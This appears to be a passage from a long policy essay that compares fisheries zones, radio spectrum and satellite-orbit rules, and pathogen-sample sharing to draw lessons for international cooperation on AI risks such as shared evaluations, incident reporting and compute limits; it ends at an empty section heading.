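Zones keep foreigners out. The economist Gabriel Englander used ship-tracking data to compare fishing just inside and just outside zone boundaries, where the fish should be much the same. He found about 80% less unauthorised foreign fishing just inside, which is strong evidence that the boundaries affect where crews fish. But a state can exclude foreigners and then overfish with its own fleet, as Canada did after declaring a 200-mile zone in 1977. It expanded its fishing industry, and in 1992 it had to close the cod fishery off Newfoundland because the stock had collapsed.

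Another economist, Stephanie McWhinnie, compared about 200 fish stocks around the world. Stocks shared by several countries were more likely to be overexploited, even after she accounted for differences in biology and economic value. The Great Fish War predicts this, although shared stocks may differ from others in ways her data did not capture.

Nobody can say with much confidence how the world's fish would have fared without the zones, because most coastal states adopted them at around the same time, which left few countries for comparison, and fishing technology was improving too.

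The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classed 37.6% of 2,665 stocks as overfished in its 2026 report (Mongabay, *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par*, 2026), up from 35.5% previously (Global Seafood Alliance, *FAO's most detailed fishery review shows positive trends and regional gaps*). Part of the increase reflects new methods and newly included stocks (Wyke, *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, 2026). Sustainable stocks supply 72.6% of the catch because larger stocks tend to do better.

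Ownership alone cannot explain why fish stocks are in better condition in some regions than in others. More than 85% of stocks are fished sustainably off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, but over half are overfished off northwest Africa, according to Science Africa's *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial*. Coastal states in both regions have the same legal rights. Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that insufficient management was a bigger problem than illegal fishing, and that managing some low-value stocks would cost far too much.

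Some stocks do well without a single owner. Wyke reports that just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable, even though tuna cross many borders and depend on international bodies for management. All 15 monitored stocks around Antarctica are sustainable too, and an international commission manages most fishing there. However, tuna is valuable enough to pay for good management, and few vessels fish in the Antarctic.

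### The mackerel dispute

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic are an example of what can happen when several owners share one stock. In the mid-2000s the fish spread into Icelandic waters, where they had been rare. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 tonnes in 2008, according to *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises governments on these stocks.

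Iceland argued that it was entitled to fish mackerel in its own zone, and countries that had fished mackerel for decades did not want to give up their shares. In 2014, for example, Iceland set its own quota of 147,547 tonnes (IceNews, *Iceland sets mackerel quota*, 2014). The Faroe Islands and others also set quotas that suited them. The figures in the table are in thousands of tonnes and come from ICES unless the text below names another source.

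| Year | Scientific advice | Declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 545 | 532 | 661 |
| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 |
| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) |
| 2026 | 174 | 299 (limit agreed by four states) | about 400 (forecast) |

Before the dispute, fleets were already catching more than scientists advised, by 5% to 25% a year from 2000 to 2004. Since 2010 the average excess has been 39%. Only 14% of the 2024 catch came from international waters, so most of the overfishing happened in zones where a government had full authority to prevent it. The zones gave each government a legal right to set its own quota, and together the quotas allowed a larger catch than scientists advised.

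The countries found it easier to agree in small groups. Norway, the Faroe Islands and the UK agreed on mackerel quotas in June 2024 (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024). In September 2025 ICES found that the spawning stock had fallen below its danger level and advised a limit of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 77% less than the expected 2025 catch. Most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters, rejected an EU proposal to follow that advice (WeAreAquaculture, *Looming mackerel crisis in North-East Atlantic as fishing states reject scientific advice*).

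On 15 December 2025 Iceland joined the other three countries in a mackerel deal that runs through 2028. Their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) set a total catch limit of 299,010 tonnes and gave the four countries 79.45% of it. That share, about 237,600 tonnes, was 36% more than scientists had advised for all countries combined. The EU and Greenland, which also have mackerel in their waters, did not take part.

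The EU had decided in December to cut its catch by 70%, in line with the advice. According to AFP, it failed to persuade its neighbours to cut more than 48%, and on 30 March 2026 it settled for the same cut. French fishing representatives had complained that the four countries could overfish and still sell their catch in the EU. A government that slowed AI development on its own would probably hear similar complaints from its companies.

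The four-country deal was still much better than nothing. ICES estimated a 57% chance that the stock would be below the danger level in 2027 if countries kept to the deal's limit of 299,010 tonnes, compared with 50% if they followed ICES's advice and 79% if catches stayed at the 2025 level. The 2026 catch will probably reach about 400,000 tonnes, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026). That is more than twice what ICES advised but about 47% less than the 2025 catch.

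In September 2026 ICES estimated the spawning stock of mackerel at 3.2 million tonnes and doubled its recommended catch for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes. A Scottish industry leader said the recovery vindicated the four countries' decision (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, replied that the stock had fallen by 72% since 2016 and had come dangerously close to collapse. One better year cannot show whether the decision was right, because stocks also depend on how many young fish survive.

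### Norway and Russia in the Barents Sea

The countries in the mackerel dispute are mostly allies or close partners. Norway and Russia are neither, but in October 2026 they agreed to raise their cod and haddock quotas for 2027 despite disputes over access to fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*).

Norwegian and Russian scientists have also kept working together. ICES suspended Russia's participation in March 2022, and Russia formally left in December 2025. The scientists now assess the shared stocks in a separate group, using methods and catch rules they had agreed through ICES, as Howell, Aune and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*.

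This counts against the view that rivalry decides whether states cooperate. A better explanation is that only two countries have to agree on cod, and they settled how to divide it in the 1970s. Mackerel is shared among six parties with no accepted division. Rivalry still makes a difference, since it ended Russia's participation in the wider scientific body.

### Attempts to repair the system

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, in force since 2001, was meant to fill the gap in the 1982 convention on fish that move between national zones and the high seas. It requires states to exchange catch data, be more cautious when evidence is weak, and manage these stocks through regional bodies. Only countries that join such a body or follow its rules may fish the stocks it regulates. Members may board and inspect each other's vessels on the high seas.

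Regional bodies still depend on their members to divide the catch. Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that the commission for Atlantic tuna again failed to allocate yellowfin in November 2026. Its members had agreed on a total limit but not on who should fish less, and fleets had exceeded that limit for 12 years.

NEAFC has recently been tougher with Russia, which set itself a mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026. Since 28 August the commission has capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members from refuelling vessels that exceed the cap or taking fish from them at sea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The EU, the UK and Iceland also agreed to keep such vessels out of their ports, according to Perishable News' *The European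 Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). They can do this because they control the ports, which supports the argument that national control helps states enforce agreements, although states can use that control more easily against an unpopular outsider than against each other.

The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since September 2025, bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for unregulated fishing on the high seas. A government may still subsidise fishing of an overfished stock if it has measures in place to rebuild the stock. The agreement does not cover most subsidies for building bigger fleets. It will lapse after four years unless members agree on broader rules or decide to keep it.

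The high-seas treaty, in force since January 2026, covers waters beyond any country's zone. It lets governments create protected areas there and requires them to assess the environmental effects of new activities. However, it leaves fishing quotas to existing regional bodies and does nothing about overfishing inside national zones, where most mackerel are caught.

### What carries over to AI

Ownership of the sea helped most where the harm stayed inside the border. A country that overfishes a stock found only in its own waters loses its own future catch, so it has a reason to stop, although it may act too late, as Canada did. A government has good reason to regulate an AI system that could disrupt its own hospitals. It has less reason to restrain a profitable model that foreigners might use to attack hospitals elsewhere. It has the authority to restrain the developer, but other countries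 would receive most of the benefit, as they do when one country limits its mackerel catch.

The mackerel dispute is a poor guide to whether states will share evidence about AI risks, because evidence, unlike fish, is not used up when it is shared. Even in fisheries, sharing evidence was easier than following the scientific advice. The four countries that exceeded that advice also promised in their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* to keep contributing to the surveys it was based on. A scientific panel on AI might likewise get good data from governments that then ignore its conclusions.

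The closer parallel is with agreed limits on frontier AI, such as a cap on each country's training compute. Governments would have to divide the total, and countries that were catching up would object to shares based on past use, as Iceland did. The Barents Sea case suggests that the United States and China could keep such an agreement despite their rivalry if they settled the shares early and could check each other's figures. Checking would be harder than in fisheries, because scientists can estimate a fish stock from surveys and tagged fish, while a developer can train a model inside a building that outsiders never enter.

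Countries can also let a depleted fish stock recover by fishing less, but they cannot recall model weights that have leaked. The countries negotiating over mackerel took 15 years to reach a partial deal, and there were still fish left to divide when they reached it.

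## Radio spectrum and satellite orbits: sovereign use under shared rules

India's 2019 draft e-commerce policy compared data to both a mine and radio spectrum. Spectrum is the more encouraging comparison for cooperation, because nearly all governments follow shared rules about who uses which frequencies while still deciding who may transmit on their territory. The rules are in the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty dating from 1906. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, administers the treaty. The ITU's constitution calls frequencies and satellite orbits "limited natural resources", but does not describe them as national.

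### Why owners coordinate

Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency near a border interfere with each other. Suppose neighbouring countries A and B can each use channel 1, which carries further, or channel 2.

| | B uses channel 1 | B uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses channel 1 | 0 for each | 3 for A, 2 for B |
| A uses channel 2 | 2 for A, 3 for B | 0 for each |

If the two countries agree that A gets channel 1, B may resent it, but moving to channel 1 would cut B's payoff from 2 to 0. Neither country has a reason to break the agreement, even if nobody enforces it and both regard the airwaves as their own. A country that exceeds its mackerel quota, by contrast, benefits from breaking its agreement because it keeps the extra fish.

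The countries can still argue about who gets the better channel. Most disputes over satellites are of this kind.

### How a government registers a satellite

Companies cannot apply to the ITU themselves, so a government files on their behalf. Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, sets out the current procedure for satellites that could interfere with other countries' systems:

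1. **Advance notice.** The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a request describing the satellite's orbit and frequencies. The Bureau checks that it follows the rules, identifies the countries it might affect and publishes the details. It is supposed to do this within four months.
2. **Coordination.** Other governments have four months to comment. The filing government must then negotiate with those whose systems could suffer interference.
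3. **Entry in the register.** The government submits the final details, and the Bureau records them in the Master International Frequency Register. Other countries must take a recorded system into account when they assign frequencies of their own.
4. **Use.** The satellite must be operating within seven years of the original request.

Filing early gives a government a strong bargaining position but not quite ownership. Newcomers must seek agreement from those who filed before them, though the ITU helps them by requiring both sides to make every effort to find a solution. If talks fail, a government can sometimes still register its satellite by showing that it tried to reach agreement, but it must then eliminate any harmful interference the satellite causes.

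The seven-year deadline is easier to meet for some systems than for others. A geostationary satellite, which orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator and appears motionless from the ground, must stay at its registered position for 90 days to count as in use. *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (Zhang, 2022) explains that a constellation of thousands of satellites in lower orbits needs only one satellite to count as in use.

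### First-come bands and planned bands

The queue applies only in some frequency bands. It uses spectrum efficiently, because nobody has to leave frequencies empty for a country that may never need them, but it favours countries that already have satellites. As geostationary orbit filled up, ITU members therefore planned the use of other bands in advance. In these bands, every country has a reserved orbital position and some reserved spectrum, which it can take up at any time. In the plan for satellite broadcasting, for example, most countries in Europe and Africa have 10 channels each, and most in Asia and the Pacific have 12.

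The reserved positions are all in geostationary orbit, so they give a country no share of the lower orbits, where companies now want to put most of their satellites.

### The Bogotá Declaration

In December 1976, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire signed a declaration claiming sovereignty over the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory. Accounts differ on whether Brazil also signed or only observed.

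The *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976) applied the doctrine of permanent sovereignty over natural resources to the geostationary orbit. It argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it belongs to the Earth and not to outer space. The orbit was also scarce, and rich countries were filling it. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above an equatorial state would therefore need that state's permission, and the satellites already there had no right to stay. The parts of the orbit above the open sea would be the common heritage of mankind.

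The main legal obstacle was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, under which outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" (*The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit*, Denver Journal of International Law and Policy). The Bogotá Declaration's signatories replied that the treaty did not define outer space, and that countries with the technology to occupy geostationary orbit were already appropriating it in practice.

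The second reply has some force, but the argument from gravity is weak. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* points out that gravity holds every satellite in its orbit, yet the equatorial states claimed no other orbits. It also reports that the space powers and other parties to the 1967 treaty "vigorously rejected" their claim. *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002) says that ITU conferences had to debate the claim in the 1980s but did not take it seriously.

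Ecuador had been much more successful with a similar claim at sea, where its 200-mile limit of 1952 eventually became general law. Two differences probably explain this. Coastal states could enforce their fishing zones with patrol boats, whereas the equatorial states could not remove a satellite. Every coastal country also stood to gain a zone, while only a handful of countries lie on the equator.

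Poorer states instead have reserved positions in the planned bands. These are not solely due to the declaration, since the ITU attributes the plans to congestion, and its 1973 convention, which the declaration cites, had already called for equitable access. The reserved positions resolve much of the practical complaint without giving any state sovereignty over the orbit. By 2002 Colombia was proposing changes to the rules on access.

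### Paper satellites

Filing is cheap compared with building a satellite. ITU's *Cost Recovery for the Processing of Satellite Network Filings* (2026) puts the fees for a coordination request at about 20,000 Swiss francs. Governments therefore file for "paper satellites" that may never fly, to hold a place in the queue, attract investors or sell the rights. In the 1980s and 1990s a company called Tongasat, acting for the government of Tonga, filed for geostationary positions and leased them to foreign operators. Tonga gained more this way than the equatorial states did by claiming sovereignty over the orbit.

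Constellations have made the problem much larger. In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues counted filings for more than 300 constellations between 2017 and 2022, totalling over a million satellites, more than 115 times the number then operating. The largest was Rwanda's filing of September 2021 for 337,320 satellites, which press reports linked to E-Space, a company registered in France. Hill reports in *No more room in space?* that none of Rwanda's satellites has flown. France filed for another 116,640 on E-Space's behalf in June 2023.

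China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025 (CGTN, 2026). *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) compares the number filed for with the estimated 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese satellites in orbit. Chinese media replied that the filings were lawful and not a final deployment plan, according to *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful* (China in Space). Fees may help explain the timing, since a revised fee schedule took effect on 1 January 2026.

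SpaceX asked the US regulator in July 2026 for permission to launch 100,000 more satellites (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*). Companies can choose which government files for them, and SpaceX has used the United States, Norway, Germany and Tonga. Falle and colleagues worry that this could produce flags of convenience, as in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with lax rules.

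All this has slowed the procedure. The Bureau is required to process a coordination request in four months, but in March 2026 it was taking 14, down from a peak of 17 in 2025. Fees have not covered the cost of processing since 2021, according to ITU's *Satellite Network Filings* (2026). Every member gets one free filing a year, and developing countries sometimes use theirs in arrangements with large multinational companies.

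### Deployment in stages

In 2019 ITU members agreed that constellations in certain bands must grow in stages or risk losing rights. ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* gives the stages as 10% of the satellites within two years of the original seven-year deadline, 50% within five and all of them within seven. Each of the two largest constellations in China's December 2025 filings has 96,714 satellites, so each would have to meet roughly this timetable:

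| Deadline | Share required | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | One satellite | 1 |
| End of 2034 | 10% | 9,700 |
| End of 2037 | 50% | 48,400 |
| End of 2039 | 100% | 96,714 |

For comparison, about 14,500 satellites now orbit the Earth, according to *1.7 Million Satellites* (Canales, 2026). China would find the later stages very hard to meet, but it could keep its whole claim until the end of 2034 with a single satellite in each constellation.

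The rules have not discouraged large filings. Falle and colleagues found that governments had filed for over 900,000 satellites since the 2019 agreement. It is too early to say whether the deadlines will clear out the register, because a constellation filed after the agreement does not need to have 10% of its satellites in orbit until late 2028 at the earliest.

There are some signs that the ITU will enforce its deadlines. In November 2025 it rejected a British request for more time, de Selding reported in the trade publication Space Intel Report. A year later it gave the Open Cosmos broadband network an extension but halved the size of the network's constellation.

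### When interference does not hurt both sides

The ITU has no enforcement powers and relies on national regulators. This works well when both sides want a clear signal, but less well when one side loses little from the interference or wants to cause it. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record cases of both problems. Italian radio stations have interfered with broadcasts in neighbouring countries. Most of these countries reported little progress towards a solution, despite their good relations with Italy. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania complained of interference with satellite navigation, and Lithuania has raised the matter with Russia.

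In the channel example, hostility can break an agreement that otherwise needs no enforcement, even though both countries' ownership of their airwaves is undisputed. Suppose B minds A's success and subtracts *k* times A's payoff from its own, as in the earlier example of sharing a safety finding. Keeping to channel 2 is then worth 2 − 3*k* to B and jamming channel 1 is worth 0, so B prefers to jam if *k* is above 2/3.

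Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, raises a different problem in Iran, which is asserting its right to decide who may transmit on its territory. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board asked the United States and Norway, which file Starlink's satellite networks with the ITU, to take "immediate action to disable" terminals in Iran, according to de Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*. The case was still on the board's agenda in March 2026. The United States would not lose any signal of its own by ignoring the request.

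### The 2027 conference

ITU members revise the Radio Regulations at a world conference every four years or so. They decide by consensus, and the new rules bind them without another round of treaty ratification, which makes the system unusually easy to update. The next conference is in Shanghai in October and November 2027. Its agenda, published by the ITU, includes:

- unauthorised ground terminals such as those in Iran;
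- equitable access to several satellite bands between 37.5 and 51.4 gigahertz;
- satellites that connect directly to ordinary mobile phones;
- protection of radio astronomy from constellations;
- communications on and around the Moon;
- the procedure for satellite filings itself.

About 80% of the ITU's 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC-27) will concern space, according to de Selding's *ITU WRC-27, its agenda heavily laden with space issues, risks setting aside key policies*. Experts told him that the agenda may be too full, and that governments might let their companies go ahead without international coordination if decisions are delayed.

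American satellite executives also worry about China's influence as host of WRC-27, Via Satellite's *China’s Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators* (2026) reported. They have called for a stronger national position and more allies at the conference. The United States settled its position on 20 agenda items in November 2026, according to SatNews' *United States Finalizes 20 Agenda Item Positions Ahead of WRC-27 Spectrum Negotiations* (2026). The United States and China restrict each other's access to technology, but each still needs the other to avoid interfering with its frequencies.

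### Which AI problems resemble interference

Some cooperation on AI risks has the same structure. If two safety institutes score dangerous capabilities on different scales, neither can easily use the other's results. Both gain from a common method, such as the joint guidance on testing that safety institutes have published. The same is true of a standard format for incident reports. Governments may argue over whose format to adopt, as they would over channel 1, but they can agree on one and still treat every model and chip as a national asset. For problems like these, ownership does not seem to obstruct cooperation.

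However, a common format does not oblige anyone to send a report. A government that keeps its incidents secret will face no immediate harm, whereas a broadcaster that uses an occupied frequency suffers interference at once.

Safety rules are harder still. Suppose skipping a test saves a country's developers 2 and causes expected harm of 5, of which 1 falls at home and 4 abroad. The country gains 1 by skipping the test, so an agreement to run it needs some form of enforcement, as a fishing quota does.

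Dividing any future limit on training compute could also repeat a problem seen with spectrum. If countries received shares according to the data centres they said they planned to build, they would have an incentive to announce data centres they did not intend to build. Reserving an equal share for each country would avoid this and give countries without AI developers something to lease, but the countries with the most compute would have to agree.

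Violations of shared AI rules would also be harder to detect than violations of radio rules. A broadcaster can hear another station on its frequency, but a country may not find out that a foreign developer skipped a safety test until the model causes harm.

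## Pathogen samples and benefit-sharing: the closest comparison

Unlike radio interference, a new virus can spread for weeks before anyone abroad knows about it. The government that finds it has samples that could help other countries make tests and vaccines, and can decide whether to send them. A government with evidence of a dangerous AI system can similarly decide whether to share that evidence. States have argued for twenty years over who owns virus samples. Their ownership claims have stopped countries from sharing samples, but have also led manufacturers to pay for them.

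### How samples became sovereign property

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has run a flu surveillance network since 1952. National laboratories send samples from patients to a few reference laboratories, which track how the viruses are changing and choose strains for vaccines. Companies use those strains to make and sell vaccines. For half a century laboratories exchanged samples freely, and the countries that supplied them had no contractual right to anything in return.

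The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, applied the idea of permanent sovereignty to genes. Each state has sovereign rights over the genetic resources in its territory, so foreigners who want them need the government's informed consent and must agree terms with it. The terms usually include benefit-sharing, which gives those who supply a resource part of what others make from it. The negotiators were thinking mainly of plants that companies might turn into medicines or crops, but their definition of genetic material included microbes. Governments later agreed that the treaty did not cover human genetic material, although some restrict its export under other laws.

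The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, in force since 2014, requires countries to check that researchers and companies on their territory obtained foreign genetic resources legally. Governments must take health emergencies into account when they write access laws, and specialised agreements can replace the protocol for particular resources. The United States has ratified neither the protocol nor its parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity.

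### Indonesia stops sharing bird flu samples

In December 2006 Indonesia stopped sending flu samples to WHO's network, as Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) recounts. Indonesia was then the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, which scientists feared would cause the next pandemic. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The company had obtained the strain through WHO's network without Indonesia's permission, although WHO had promised in 2005 that its laboratories would ask before passing samples on.

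Supari argued that the virus belonged to Indonesia under the 1992 convention, a position that became known as viral sovereignty. She expected rich countries to buy most of any vaccine, leaving Indonesia to pay commercial prices for whatever remained. This largely happened in the 2009 flu pandemic, which was caused by a different virus. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and the 78 million donated doses that WHO distributed mostly arrived after the worst had passed.

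Critics thought the claim was dangerous. Richard Holbrooke, a former US ambassador to the UN, and the science writer Laurie Garrett argued in the Washington Post in 2008 that a virus in one country threatens all the others, so no government should be free to withhold it. Others found it odd to apply a treaty on conserving species to a virus that everyone wanted to eliminate. Supari also hurt her case by suggesting that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons. But her critics' legal case was fairly weak, because WHO's revised health regulations, in force from 2007, required governments to report outbreaks but did not expressly require them to hand over samples.

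Indonesia sent WHO only a few samples over the next two years. By WHO's count, the country had 66 of the world's 132 confirmed human cases of H5N1 in 2007 and 2008, and 57 of the 92 deaths. Foreign laboratories therefore could not reliably tell whether the virus there was becoming resistant to drugs or better at spreading between people. In 2008 Indonesia also stopped announcing each death promptly, so the dispute began to affect basic information as well as samples. No H5N1 pandemic followed, and nobody can show that the halt caused any deaths, but it did increase the risk that the world would miss the start of a pandemic.

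### The 2011 influenza framework

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiations. It covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic but not seasonal flu. Countries are expected to share samples promptly under two standard contracts known as material transfer agreements.

The first contract is for laboratories inside WHO's network, which may exchange samples with each other but should not seek patents on them. The second is for everyone else, including manufacturers. A company that makes flu vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two commitments from a list:

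- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it;
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate antiviral treatments;
- reserve antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it to them without royalties.

WHO can negotiate vaccine shares of 5% to 20%. Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when governments negotiated the framework. Most of this money goes to improving laboratories, surveillance and other preparations in countries that need help, and WHO keeps the rest for emergencies.

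These contracts give WHO a claim to about a tenth of future pandemic flu vaccine, which it estimates at around 400 million doses. At two doses each, that would protect less than 3% of the world's population, enough for many health workers but not much more. Manufacturers do make the yearly payments, but no flu pandemic has yet tested whether they will deliver the promised vaccine. A manufacturer's own government might also stop the doses from leaving the country. In 2021, for instance, India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccines that its largest producer had promised to other countries.

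The framework has not stopped countries from withholding samples either. The New York Times reported in 2018 that China had kept samples of another bird flu virus, H7N9, from American laboratories for more than a year. China was among the countries that had adopted the framework, and the two governments were in a trade dispute at the time, so rivalry is a more likely explanation than a grievance about vaccines.

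Still, the framework is the only international scheme under which manufacturers regularly pay for a system of sharing samples, and it would probably not exist if Indonesia had kept sending samples. Developing countries had complained about access to vaccines for years without getting anything comparable. Indonesia got attention by withholding samples that manufacturers and richer governments needed.

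### Delays under national access laws

The framework leaves other pathogens to national laws, which can slow sharing even when a government wants to help. Brazil passed a new law on genetic resources in 2015 but had not finished the detailed rules when Zika, a virus that causes birth defects, spread there. Researchers were unsure whether they could legally send samples abroad. The Associated Press reported in February 2016 that Brazil had shared fewer than 20 samples, an estimate a regional WHO official accepted. Experts said they needed hundreds or thousands of samples to develop accurate tests and track the virus's spread.

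Laboratories in WHO's network have reported similar problems with seasonal flu. Experts choose the vaccine strains twice a year, in February and September, so a sample delayed a few weeks by a permit can miss one decision and have to wait about six months for the next.

This evidence is fairly limited. People report the cases that went wrong, which don't show how often access laws delay samples or how long the average delay is. But the Brazilian case suggests that unclear rules can do as much damage as strict ones. A safety institute that doesn't know whether it may legally send an incident record abroad would probably not send it.

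### Sequences that travel without a sample

Scientists can now do much of this work without a physical sample. A lab reads the virus's genetic code and publishes it as a text file, called a sequence, which others can download and use to design tests and vaccines.

GISAID, a database launched in 2008 during the dispute with Indonesia, was meant to make countries comfortable with sharing sequences. Users must register, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. It has received more than 15 million sequences of the COVID-19 virus. However, suppliers get credit but not medicines, and Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, points out that no database has terms that ensure fair access to the products companies develop from its data.

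The first COVID-19 sequences show how much a short delay can matter. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January 2020, but officials had told them not to publish without permission. On 11 January the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen allowed an Australian colleague to post his team's sequence online anyway, and China's disease control agency released its own through the GISAID database at about the same time. The American company Moderna finalized its vaccine design two days later, before it had a sample of the virus. Chinese officials were controlling bad news and had not asked for a share of any vaccine, so a benefit-sharing scheme would not have prevented the delay.

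### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

On 24 November 2021 South African scientists reported a new COVID-19 variant, soon named Omicron, to WHO. Within days Britain, the United States, the EU and many others had restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch officials then found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, which showed that it had already reached Europe. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting variants, and its scientists warned that the flight bans could delay the laboratory supplies they needed to study Omicron.

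Governments had some reason to restrict travel while they knew so little about Omicron. But a country that expects to lose tourism and trade when it reports a danger has a reason to look for dangers less carefully or to delay reporting them. A promise of vaccines may not make up for that loss. A country that reports an AI incident could face the same problem if foreign governments responded by banning its companies' products.

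### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

COVID-19 revived Indonesia's complaint on a larger scale, because many countries that had shared samples and sequences waited a long time for vaccines. WHO's members responded by adopting the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). It calls on participating manufacturers to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests as they produce them. The Peninsula reported that they must donate at least 10% and reserve the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group based in Malaysia, objected that these terms apply only once WHO has declared a pandemic emergency, and that only the donated 10% is guaranteed.

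None of this has taken effect. Governments left the rules for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and they cannot ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Negotiators failed to finish the annex by May 2026, so WHO's members gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals that governments discussed in July 2026.

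The Africa Group proposed a "federated model" in which countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, in their own laboratories or with hosts they choose. The EU proposed a "hybrid model" that would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with several ways to get access. Both proposals include binding contracts and an identifier that would follow each sample and any sequence made from it. The table lists the main disputes, based on Buder and on *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, Third World Network, 2026).

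| Question | Many developing countries | The EU and many other developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| When should manufacturers commit to sharing benefits? | Before they get access, under standard contracts in the annex | Later for some users, with terms that depend on who they are and what they do |
| When do suppliers receive benefits? | In early outbreaks and international emergencies as well as pandemics | Some want the pathogens but would not promise products before a pandemic |
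| Which pathogens does the annex cover? | Those that meet a closed definition | Those in an open-ended definition |
| When must a country notify WHO? | After it has assessed the risk | Within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen |
| Is sharing a legal duty? | Only if the benefits are good enough | Yes, and promptly |

The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament that the developing countries' "transactional approach" was unlikely to get good results (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). The EU and other industrialised countries also argue that requiring contracts from the start of research could slow the work, burden small companies and lead users to avoid the system.

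Indonesia now speaks for the Group for Equity, a negotiating bloc of 33 mostly developing countries. It replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had promised (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The group includes China, India and Pakistan, which have taken the same side despite their rivalries. In these talks, a country's position seems to depend more on whether it expects to supply pathogens or sell medicines than on which countries it distrusts.

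Negotiators met again for two weeks in November 2026 without finishing the annex. It is due to go to member states in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Patnaik (2026) reports in *A Closer Look* that informal talks continued in Geneva in early December.

### How much leverage does a sample give?

The developing countries' strategy depends on manufacturers signing a contract to get the pathogen. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that they will, because companies can often get the same virus or its sequence elsewhere. Suppose that each country with a virus has an 80% chance of withholding it, independently of the others. The chance that a manufacturer gets nothing is 80% if one country has the virus, 51% (0.8³) if three have it, and 11% if ten have it. Indonesia had unusual leverage because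 so many of the human cases were there. A country in the middle of a pandemic has very little leverage unless it has agreed with the others to act together.

Love also argues that it may be impractical to trace which sequence a company used, and that the conditions on access would hinder scientists. He would instead enforce benefit-sharing when a company seeks approval to sell its product, since governments can refuse that approval. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan rejected the claim that companies can simply get pathogens elsewhere, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access. That is true, but the difference may not matter to a company in a hurry. Love's alternative also has a weakness, because several of the governments with the largest markets, and therefore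 the most power over sales, are reluctant to impose strict terms on manufacturers.

### American deals for samples

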